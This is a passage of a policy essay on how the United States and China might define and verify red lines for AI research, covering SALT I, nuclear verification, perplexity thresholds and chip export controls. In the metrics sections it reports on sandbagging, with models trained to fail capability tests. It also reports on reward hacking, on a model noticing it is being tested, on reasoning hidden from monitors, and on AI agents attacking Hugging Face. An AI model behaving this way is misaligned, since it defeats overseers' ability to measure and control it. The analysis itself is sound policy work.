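An openly one-sided line avoids these drawbacks. Washington would say that its own companies may continue because they are safer or answer to a democratic government. The threat would be easy to believe, since a state that is ahead wants to stay ahead, but the assurance would be nearly worthless, because complying would leave China exposed to whatever American companies built next. American policy already leans this way. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reports that Trump's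 speech came days after Washington moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. A one-sided line would also give American companies a reason to lobby for strict enforcement against their Chinese competitors.

A compromise would apply the line to both countries but exempt projects that people supervise. This fits what both governments say about human control, and it would place little burden on American companies. OpenAI reports that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. A declaration could list those decisions and require a named person to make each one.

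The weakness of the exemption is that supervision can become a formality. At OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays to each human workday, a researcher who spent all eight hours on review would have about two and a half hours for each agent's day of work. At a ratio of 100, the researcher would have less than five minutes. The ratio counts effort rather than useful results, so it may overstate how much there is to review. But a foreign government would find it very hard to tell real supervision from a routine sign-off, so any laboratory in either country could claim the exemption.

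The government could also say nothing, which would leave its companies unrestricted and avoid the charge of hypocrisy. But the rival would still draw conclusions from what the companies do. OpenAI has published a date of March 2028 for its automated researcher. A Chinese planner who feared recursive self-improvement in an American laboratory might treat that date as a deadline for acting, and Washington would have said nothing to correct that reading.

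### Giving something up first

States have sometimes bound themselves before their rivals did, hoping the rivals would follow. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. He did not wait for Moscow to do the same. His advisers thought the weapons unreliable, the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and poorer countries might learn from an American programme how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

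The decision helped produce the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans the weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its own programme in secret, partly behind a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, but Boris Yeltsin admitted the military cause in 1992.

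The Soviet programme began decades before Nixon's restraint, so the restraint did not cause it, but some in Moscow doubted that the restraint was real. Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were still making the weapons in secret. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff has argued that American intelligence added to this suspicion by feeding Moscow false reports of a hidden programme. A government that promised to hold back its AI laboratories would have to stop its own spies from feeding rivals false reports that it was breaking the promise.

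When Nixon renounced biological weapons, the United States could tolerate cheating by a rival because it still had nuclear weapons. A state that stopped its own work on recursively self-improving AI would have no such fallback if superintelligence gave the winner total dominance. Nixon also controlled the laboratories he closed, whereas an American president stopping AI work would have to restrain private companies.

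A later promise was much narrower. In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, scattering more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris. On 18 April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from the ground. That December the UN General Assembly called on all states to make the same commitment, by 155 votes to 9 with 9 abstentions. Russia and China voted against. More than 30 countries have since made the pledge.

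The United States gave up very little when Vice President Harris pledged in 2022 that it would not conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. It had already shown in 1985 and 2008 that it could destroy satellites with missiles, and the pledge did not restrict possessing the missiles, or jamming and other ways of attacking satellites. Russia and China objected to these gaps. Rivals would make the same complaint about an American threshold for AI if it were set just above what American companies had already built. The pledge's narrow scope also limited how much it could improve security. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon, which it could work on without the kind of test that Harris had renounced.

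Still, the pledge was easy to check, because a shattered satellite leaves debris that many countries can track. A comparable promise for AI might be that no company will let an AI system begin a large training run without a person's written approval. Companies could easily follow this rule, but a violation would leave no similar physical evidence for a foreign government to detect.

### Binding the use of AI

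A government that will not hold back its AI laboratories could instead commit to limits on how it uses the AI they build. In *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), Patell of the research organization GovAI and Guest of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy examine how the United States might do this. They imagine that American companies build AI powerful enough to give the United States a decisive strategic advantage. They call using this advantage to threaten another country's survival "trampling". Demonstrating restraint means persuading rivals that the United States would not trample them, so that they have less reason to attack first.

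The government would make the promise, although companies build the AI. Patell and Guest answer that the government buys AI from these companies and may become more closely involved with them. Rivals may also not distinguish the companies from the government. When DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company, built a program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated its abilities as an extension of American state power.

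Two problems recur in the paper. The "power shift" problem is that a loss that would hurt the United States today might not matter once AI had made it far richer and stronger. The "type shift" problem is that leaders change, and so do the aims of those who stay. If OpenAI met its goal in March 2028, for example, Americans would elect a new president eight months later, and Beijing would have to trust a successor it could not yet identify.

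Patell and Guest consider four kinds of costly signal, the method that Fearon analysed for threats, and apply them to reassurance.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Example | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks the promise | A public vow to respect sovereignty | The gain from breaking it may be larger |
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent on making AI respect the vow | An aggressive state would pay too |
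| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | Continuing that work year after year | An aggressive state would pay too |
| Reducible | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping the promise | Assets that a third party holds | The sum may have to be impossibly large |

Their model shows why sunk costs do so little to prove a state's good intentions. One state expects to gain a decisive advantage, and its rival can start a preventive war before that happens. The first state may be restrained, with no wish to use the advantage, or aggressive. Suppose a war would cost each side 50, and using the advantage against the rival would be worth 1,000 to an aggressive government. A restrained government would spend up to 50 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would spend up to 1,050, because avoiding the war would also let it use the advantage. An aggressive government would therefore be willing to match whatever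 a restrained one spent.

Tying hands works in the model only if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least 1,000. Then both kinds of government make the promise and keep it, so the rival is safe without learning which kind it faces. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment by Takei which found that audience costs can support assurances, but they doubt that ordinary audience costs could be so high, especially if the country seemed to gain from breaking the promise. Foreign governments could also do little to punish a state that no longer needed them.

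Reducible costs do not depend on anyone's disapproval. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its word. Patell and Guest see three difficulties. Washington might wait to break its word until it got the chips back, it is hard to decide how many chips to place abroad, and a state with a decisive advantage might take the chips back by force.

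Patell and Guest also discuss "foreclosure guarantees", which would make trampling impossible instead of just discouraging it. The US government could ensure that American AI systems lacked the dangerous abilities or would refuse to use them, though nobody yet knows how to make AI systems refuse reliably. Rivals would have to verify both that the known systems had these limits and that no secret systems existed without them. An obedient system might also help to build a successor without the limits, and ordinary scientific discoveries made with AI could lead to new weapons. Patell and Guest also consider weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack, and penalties that begin automatically after an American first strike, but they think both are far outside what Washington would accept today.

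They think the government could start now on more modest measures. It could write respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how an AI system should behave, appoint officials with a record of restraint, and give Congress more say over first strikes and covert action. The legislation would need careful wording. One earlier bill covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were likely to last, more than a week, so it might not have covered an attack by AI-designed weapons. Stricter oversight of secret weapons programmes could also backfire by leading rivals to think such weapons were on the way.

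Modest measures might be enough because a rival is unlikely to be certain that it will be trampled. Suppose trampling would do China 500 units of harm and a preventive war 50, so that China attacks if it puts the chance of trampling above 10 per cent. It sees a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 50 per cent chance that Washington would then use it. Multiplying these gives a 15 per cent chance of trampling, so China attacks. If American restraint lowered only the last figure, to 30 per cent, the chance of trampling would be 9 per cent and China would wait. Patell and Guest add that the promise of restraint need not be permanent if China expects to catch up.

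The case for restraint is stronger here than in their model, where the advantage is certain and total, but it depends on how close the rival already is to attacking. The argument also assumes that China mainly fears what the United States would do with a superintelligence. If China were more afraid that an American laboratory would lose control of one, it would want limits on the research itself, and it could cite the attack on Hugging Face as an example.

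## Agreeing on definitions with a rival

A government that sets a limit on AI research needs to define it, either alone or with its rival. It can write its own definition in days and include exactly what it wants, but the rival has not accepted that definition and may ignore it. Negotiating a definition can take years, but each side learns something about the other's plans from the wording the other resists, and can afterwards hold the other to the agreed text.

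### Heavy missiles, 1972

The United States tried both methods in its first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) with the Soviet Union. The talks opened in November 1969 and ended on 26 May 1972, when Nixon and Brezhnev signed the *Interim Agreement* (1972) in Moscow. The agreement barred both countries for five years from starting to build new fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). They could put newer missiles into existing launchers but could not convert a launcher for "light" ICBMs into one for "heavy" ICBMs. The United States wanted this rule because heavy Soviet missiles could carry enough large warheads to threaten American Minuteman missiles in their silos.

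The agreement does not specify how big a missile must be to count as heavy. American negotiators pressed for a common definition, but the Soviet delegation would not accept one. On the day of the signing, the American delegation put its regret on record and stated that it would treat any ICBM as heavy if its volume was "significantly greater" than that of the biggest light missile either country then operated. It added that it expected Moscow to take this into account, but it named no consequence if Moscow did not.

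The largest light missile then in service was the Soviet SS-11. In April 1973, less than a year after the American statement, the Soviet Union began flight-testing its replacement, the SS-19, which was about 50 percent larger by volume. The SS-19 could lift several times the payload and carried six warheads that could each hit a different target. The Pentagon's OSD Historical Office describes the new generation of Soviet missiles, with their heavy payloads and better accuracy, as a real threat to Minuteman.

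Washington could complain about the SS-19 but could not fairly call it a breach, because Moscow had openly rejected the definition beforehand. The statement may have misled Americans more than it restrained Soviet engineers. At a White House briefing on 15 June 1972, Kissinger said the agreement contained a safeguard against replacing light missiles with anything larger than the heaviest existing light missile. *Safeguard in SALT*, a polemic on the website of the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly, quotes this assurance to argue that either the safeguard did not exist or the Soviets were violating it.

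Another critical account, the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, argues that the terms stayed undefined because of weapons that Moscow was developing or about to test. The date of the SS-19's first flight fits this explanation. If it is right, the Soviet refusal to define the terms was a useful warning that a larger missile was coming.

The Americans protected their own new weapon too. According to the encyclopedia article *SALT Treaties*, the United States successfully tested missiles with multiple warheads during a year's delay before the talks, five years ahead of the Soviet Union. The agreement counted launchers and put no limit on multiple warheads, so both countries could keep adding warheads without adding launchers.

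Moscow also made a unilateral statement. On 17 May 1972 its delegation asserted that if America's NATO allies built additional modern missile submarines, the Soviet Union would have the right to build more too. The American delegation rejected this, and both sides repeated their positions on the day of the signing.

The two sides did better on the size of silos. They agreed that modernization would not "significantly" increase a silo's dimensions. The American negotiator, Gerard Smith, said this meant no more than 10 to 15 per cent, and his Soviet counterpart, Vladimir Semenov, replied that Moscow understood it the same way. But the number could still be read in more than one way. A silo that is 15 per cent wider but no deeper has 32 per cent more volume, while one that is 15 per cent wider and 15 per cent deeper has 52 per cent more. Soviet engineers also found they could fit a much larger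 missile into a silo of nearly the same size by leaving less empty space around it.

In November 1975, an American paper attached to the *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975) listed the definition of a heavy ICBM as unresolved. The two countries agreed on one in June 1979, in the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (SALT II). The treaty defined a heavy ICBM as one with a greater launch weight or payload than the heaviest light ICBM that either side had deployed by the day of signing. That light missile was the Soviet SS-19. The Americans' own definition would have classed it as heavy, but after seven years they accepted it as light to get a common definition.

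### A rough number and an exact zero

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, uses a rough but practical measure called a "significant quantity", which is approximately the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb. It is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium. Neither figure is a physical minimum. The Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and in 1995 Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council argued that the agency should cut its quantities to about an eighth of their current size, because a skilled designer needs much less.

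The agency kept its numbers, and they have remained useful because inspectors can weigh and sample the material. It uses the figure of 8 kilograms of plutonium to help decide how often inspectors visit and how small a loss they should be able to notice. A loss of that size does not automatically lead to punishment.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans every nuclear explosion but does not define the term. The United States interprets the ban as "zero yield", which rules out any experiment that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. Earlier in the negotiations, the nuclear powers wanted to allow tests with yields from about two kilograms of TNT to hundreds of tonnes.

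In May 2019, the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, Robert Ashley, said that Russia was probably not keeping to the zero-yield standard. In February 2026, an American official accused China of carrying out an explosive test in June 2020. Russia and China denied the accusations. Distant seismic stations cannot detect an explosion of a few kilograms inside a steel chamber, so outsiders cannot easily settle such a dispute.

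A ban on any AI recursion at all would be like the zero-yield rule, but harder to define, because nobody has agreed what a recursion looks like on the smallest scale. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, write that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements. Under a 1987 treaty, for example, inspectors measured neutrons from warheads to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz find no counterpart for AI. Researchers have begun to work out what happens inside a model, but they don't understand it well enough to produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

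### What a rival could measure

A measure of AI is useful between rivals only if each can check the other's figure without revealing too much of its own research. The main candidates vary in how well they meet this condition.

| Yardstick | Could a rival measure it? | Could a laboratory game it? | What would the rival learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Roughly, from chips, power and time | Yes, by dividing up a run or improving its algorithms | Little, unless it also has test scores |
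| Share of AI research done by machines | Only from inside the laboratory | Easily, by relabelling work | How the laboratory does its research |
| Dangerous-capability tests | For released models, but not for secret ones | Yes, by training a model to fail | Attack methods, and what the other side fears |
| Perplexity | Only with access to the model before its final training | Very easily | How far ahead the laboratory is |

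Training compute is attractive because it is a single number and needs chips and electricity, which outsiders can partly count. American chip rules already contain numerical limits, and the AI safety laws of California and New York use 10²⁶ operations to identify the largest models. At a realistic speed of about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each H100 chip, China's data centre at Horinger could complete a run of that size in about 36 days, and Colossus 2 could do it in under three. A satellite can show that Colossus 2 is running, but not how much of its computing went into each model.

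A compute threshold may also miss the models that matter most. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ operations, and many had used far less. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports the disclosure and adds that Anthropic has argued since June for lowering the legal threshold to 10²⁵. A lower threshold would cover more models, but a rival would find the smaller runs harder to detect.

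The share of AI research done by machines comes closer to what strategists fear, but it depends heavily on how one counts. OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays to each human workday means that machines put in 76 per cent of the working time. If an agent's day is worth only a tenth of a researcher's, machines do 24 per cent of the work. A laboratory could honestly report either figure, and one that wanted a lower figure could classify its agents' work as product engineering or hire people to approve each step. To check, an inspector would have to read the project records, which amount to the laboratory's research plan.

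Dangerous-capability tests measure what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a biological weapons test in which novices attempt a simulation of the key steps with and without the model's help. The difference in their success rates shows how much the model helps. Developers decide in advance which results would call for stronger safeguards. But Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, warned that capability tests were not on track to fill the role that governments and companies expected.

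One reason is that tests become too easy as models improve. Understanding AI reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, in 2020, and that GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent by 2023. Scores then levelled off at about 93 per cent because around 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors. Every leading model would have passed a threshold based on such a test within a few years.

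A foreign government can also test only the models it can access. In November 2026, Anthropic's best released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4 on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. Its best unreleased model scored 186.3. A Chinese official with a paid account would have tested the weaker model. If Anthropic gave Beijing access to the unreleased model, it would reveal its best work to a competitor. If the two governments exchanged their tests, each could train its models to do badly on them.

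### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity instead, which measures how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous collection of documents.

Before each word of a four-word passage, the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. If it gave the words that actually came next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, it gave the whole passage a probability of 1/256. The fourth root of 256 is 4, so the model's perplexity is 4, equivalent on average to choosing between four equally likely words. A better model that gave the same words probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2 would have a perplexity of about 2.4, and a perfect predictor would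 have a perplexity of 1. Researchers usually quote the natural logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or loss, which is 1.39 for the first model and 0.87 for the second.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. OpenAI measures these losses on a fixed sample of its own computer code that its models have not seen in training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

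Pachocki wants laboratories to agree on limits based on loss and other measurements. Each would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models' behaviour well enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, repeated the call on 30 November, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They were addressing other companies, but governments could use the same measurements.

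Loss has one advantage as the basis for a threshold on construction. A laboratory can measure it during pretraining, before the model is finished. The next stage, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for succeeding at tasks such as writing code or solving scientific problems. Most tests for dangerous capabilities become informative only after that stage, when the laboratory already has the ability that a rival wanted to prevent.

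### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's own losses and called the measure an excellent research tool, but gave three reasons not to base a limit on it alone.

Loss does not measure the capabilities a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, but scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index rose sharply from GPT-4o to o3. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than any of them but scored below o1 and o3.

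| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. The same pattern appears in three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which each had a loss of 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

Laboratories could also make their losses look worse at almost no cost, for example by changing how training winds down or by training partly toward a goal other than predicting the next word. Customers do not pay for low loss, so nobody would notice. To lower its score on the capabilities index, a laboratory would have to sell a worse product or lie about it, and Kaplan thinks auditors would be more likely to catch the lie.

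Kaplan's third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push laboratories toward smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to chase high scores when a task rewards the wrong thing, and Anthropic trains on thousands of tasks. In the company's automated checks for misbehaviour, where lower is better, four recent models, from smallest to largest, scored 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested. According to 凤凰网, he also concedes OpenAI's opposite worry, that a better pretrained model can do more of its reasoning where monitors cannot read it.

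The first two objections seem strong, and a rival government would have more reason to press them than a competing company would. A partial cap might still slow progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, studied models whose developers publish the weights, and found that capability at a given perplexity rose about 52 per cent as fast as capability at the frontier. If that held for the leading laboratories, a cap could at best halve the speed of progress. It might not hold, since a laboratory under a cap would put all its effort into the methods still allowed.

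Comparing the losses of two countries' models would be harder than comparing those of two models from one company. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that scores depend on the data and on how each developer splits text into tokens. Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, but each company used its own data and units, so the gap doesn't show which model is better. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that readers can compare only the shapes of the two curves.

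Washington and Beijing would need to use the same test text, and neither side's models could have trained on it. Documents written after training had finished would work. Somebody would still have to run the text through each pretrained model. Chinese companies often publish theirs, so anyone could already measure many of them, but American companies keep theirs secret, so the United States would have to agree to open its laboratories. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing even OpenAI's summary figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands.

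### Wording from scientists

Scientists have been quicker than governments to agree on wording. In March 2024 Chinese and Western researchers, among them Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety and signed a statement with five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, or take actions that unduly increase its own power. None should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. The fifth red line forbids systems that can consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they could or would cross the other four.

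The line on self-improvement is close to the trigger in the invented Chinese declaration. It is stricter in requiring a person to assist as well as approve, but the statement doesn't specify how much assistance is enough. It also doesn't quantify "unduly", "substantially" or "serious". When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026, a lawyer for either government could have disputed whether the losses were serious enough to count. The researchers could agree in a couple of days partly because they had no weapons programme or company to restrain, and no way to make anyone comply.

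In the Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, more than 200 prominent people and over 70 organizations asked governments to agree on international red lines, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. The call gave examples, such as AI control of nuclear weapons and systems that copy themselves, but left governments to choose and define the lines. Less than four weeks before that deadline, the two leading AI powers had got no further than the guardrails that Trump and Xi left undefined in Shenzhen.

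Tianjiao Jiang's proposal of September 2026 is narrower and probably more useful to negotiators. He wants the United States and China to agree on one definition of "meaningful human control". According to AsiaOne, he argues that they could otherwise use the same term to justify different amounts of machine autonomy.

The phrase could mean that a person approves each target, or that a person chooses an area and a time limit, lets the machine select targets within them, and can call it back. American policy avoids the phrase and requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and the appropriate level can vary with the weapon. In 2018 China listed features of the autonomous weapons it was worried about, including that no human is involved during the whole task and that the weapon can't be stopped once started. If a weapon must have all the listed features to count, a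 manufacturer can avoid the description by adding an off switch.

A useful definition would specify the decision, the person who makes it, the information that person sees and the time available. If an officer has ten seconds to approve a target that a computer has chosen, the officer has only nominal control. For AI research, the two governments could specify the same details for the person who approves a training run.

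### From a glossary to a threshold

The governments would probably make more progress if they agreed first on words, then on numbers, and then on limits. They could begin by defining, in both languages, the few terms that the incident channel already needs, such as "incident", "training run" and "human approval". To check that they understood the definitions the same way, each side could separately classify the same 20 invented cases. They could then discuss any cases they classified differently.

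Agreement on definitions could fail for the same reason it did in 1972. A government developing something close to the threshold has reason to keep the term vague, and its rival could infer from a refusal where to look. Beijing also argues that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers, so Chinese negotiators may suspect that any American definition of a dangerous model is really meant to restrict what China can buy.

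American and Chinese testers could start by running the same tests on the same published model and comparing their results. This would show them how large their measurement errors are, and it would reveal how each side runs its tests but nothing about its best systems. Anthropic's best internal model gained 10.5 points on the capabilities index between August and November 2026, or about 3.5 a month. If two teams testing one model differed by 3 points, that gap would equal nearly a month of progress, and a threshold would need a margin of at least 3 points.

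The sequence seems most likely to break down when it moves from published models to secret ones. Kaplan wants to combine loss with a capability score, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Independent evaluators inside the laboratories would check the figures, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to accepting such evaluators. But neither is likely to accept one chosen by Beijing, and a Chinese laboratory is unlikely to welcome an American. Both sides might accept experts from a third country, but those experts would be obvious targets for spies.

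A more modest arrangement could follow SALT I, under which each side relied on its own satellites and other means of observation, promised not to interfere with the other's, and took complaints to a joint commission. For AI, the two governments could promise not to disguise data centres and meet regularly to discuss puzzling sites. These measures would support a limit on computing capacity much better than a limit on recursion.

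The last step would be for the two governments to agree on a joint threshold and a first response to crossing it, such as notifying the other side and pausing the work. Each could declare separately what it would do if the pause did not happen, since a government is unlikely to sign a text that authorizes attacks on its own companies' buildings. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that laboratories keep a new internal model away from AI research for a set number of days after training. Such a rule would be easy to write into an agreement, but only someone inside the laboratory could tell whether it was being followed.

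The other difficulty is that models could improve a lot during the negotiations. If the loss of OpenAI's models kept falling at the 2026 rate, it would drop by about 0.39 over the two and a half years that SALT I took, nearly five times the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Negotiators would do better to agree on a method for setting the number and revise the number every few months. A long notice period for withdrawal would also be a problem. The *Interim Agreement* allowed either side to withdraw on six months' notice. At the 2026 rate, the loss would fall in six months from GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.76 to about 0.68, passing through the range in which Pachocki expects transformative abilities. A government that suspected its rival of cheating would have to stay within the limit during those six months, and it might well decide not to wait.

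## Export controls read as undeclared red lines

Since October 2022 the United States has unilaterally set numerical limits on AI hardware through its export controls. Under these controls, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides who may buy advanced American chips. A Chinese analyst can infer from the limits which technology American officials fear in Chinese hands, at what performance level they start to worry, and how much trade they will give up to restrict it. In April 2025 Nvidia expected charges of up to $5.5 billion after Washington restricted a single chip. Nvidia bore most of that cost, though, so the loss is weaker evidence of the government's resolve than mobilizing troops would be.

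The controls forbid Nvidia to sell a chip but do not threaten China, and Beijing cannot tell from them what Washington would do if Chinese companies built equally good chips themselves. The bureau came a little closer to a threat in May 2025, though it was directed at companies rather than the Chinese state. It warned industry that using Huawei's Ascend chips risked breaking American rules and could lead to fines or prison, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

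### What the numbers measure

The chip limits use a measure now called total processing performance, or TPP. TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 4,992. The October 2022 rule required a licence to export a chip to China if its TPP reached 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. The A100 met both conditions. Nvidia then made the A800 for Chinese customers. It calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second.

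A year later the bureau dropped the second condition and added lower limits for some chips, starting at a TPP of 2,400 for many of them. It presented the change as closing loopholes, and the press expected updates at least once a year, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368. Washington restricted the H20 too in April 2025, then relented in July.

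| Date | Limit | What it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | TPP of 4,800, with fast data exchange | Chips for China |
| October 2023 | TPP of 4,800; lower for some chips | Chips for China |
| January 2025 | 10²⁶ operations in training | Weights of closed American models, worldwide |
| January 2026 | TPP below 21,000, with a limit on memory speed | Chips for China that may get a licence |
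| November 2026 | 12 million TPP in total | Foreign data centres serving Chinese companies |

Only the January 2025 limit applied to AI models. It was part of the Biden administration's "diffusion rule", which was meant to keep advanced models from malicious actors while letting trusted foreign users have them (*BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, 2025). The rule required a licence to export the weights of a closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights secret) if its training had used at least 10²⁶ operations. A Chinese laboratory could train its own model with ten times as many operations without breaching the rule.

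The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the diffusion rule and not enforce it, but it did not formally remove the rule until November 2026. In the meantime, it restricted some advanced models through a June 2026 Commerce Department letter that treated remote use of a model as a controlled "release". Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the letter did not identify the controlled items for which the models were supposedly required. That part of the letter therefore gave foreign governments no numerical threshold like the one they could have found in the diffusion rule in 2025.

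The bureau, by contrast, loosened its limit on chips. In January 2026 it stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200 and began reviewing applications case by case. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, including sufficient supply in the United States, independent testing there and safeguards on remote access. The H200's total processing performance (TPP) is about 15,800, more than three times the 2022 limit. Trump had said the government would take 25 per cent of the sales. Washington would find it hard to persuade Beijing that a chip threatened American survival after offering to allow its sale for a share of the revenue.

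These numbers make more sense as limits on how far China may catch up. In September 2022, three weeks before the first rule, National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan said the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies. For advanced chips, he said, it now had to maintain "as large of a lead as possible." Under that aim, China could not satisfy Washington by stopping at any particular level. The H200 decision partly returned to the policy Sullivan had rejected, since it let China buy a good chip but not the best ones.

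### Three days before the summit

The bureau released its next rule on Monday 16 November 2026, as Trump left for Asia. It took effect on Thursday, the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The rule mainly targeted Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres already doing this got 90 days to obtain a licence. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company and the exporter files reports.

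Twelve million TPP is equivalent to about 760 H200s, or less than 1 per cent of the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger. At the realistic speed used earlier for that site, they would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. The limit is therefore far too low to mark the start of a bid for superintelligence, and more likely marks where officials thought a customer was worth checking.

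Chinese companies could not buy the best chips but could use them over the internet, and *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) describes the rule's aim as preventing this kind of circumvention. The longer text, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), lists the feared uses of advanced models, including weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. It exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies because they do not pose the same threat. *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese companies can still rent computing power inside the United States.

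In the text, Washington threatens consequences only for third countries. If they tolerate evasion, it will consider import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status for them in its export control system. Unlike China, Malaysia can therefore learn from the text what it must do and what may happen if it does not.

The timing looks like a message to Xi, but there are other explanations. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* reports that officials had been working on such a rule since the summer. In the week before its release, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting chips to China. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response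 to that scandal. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* says the rule could help the department answer its critics.

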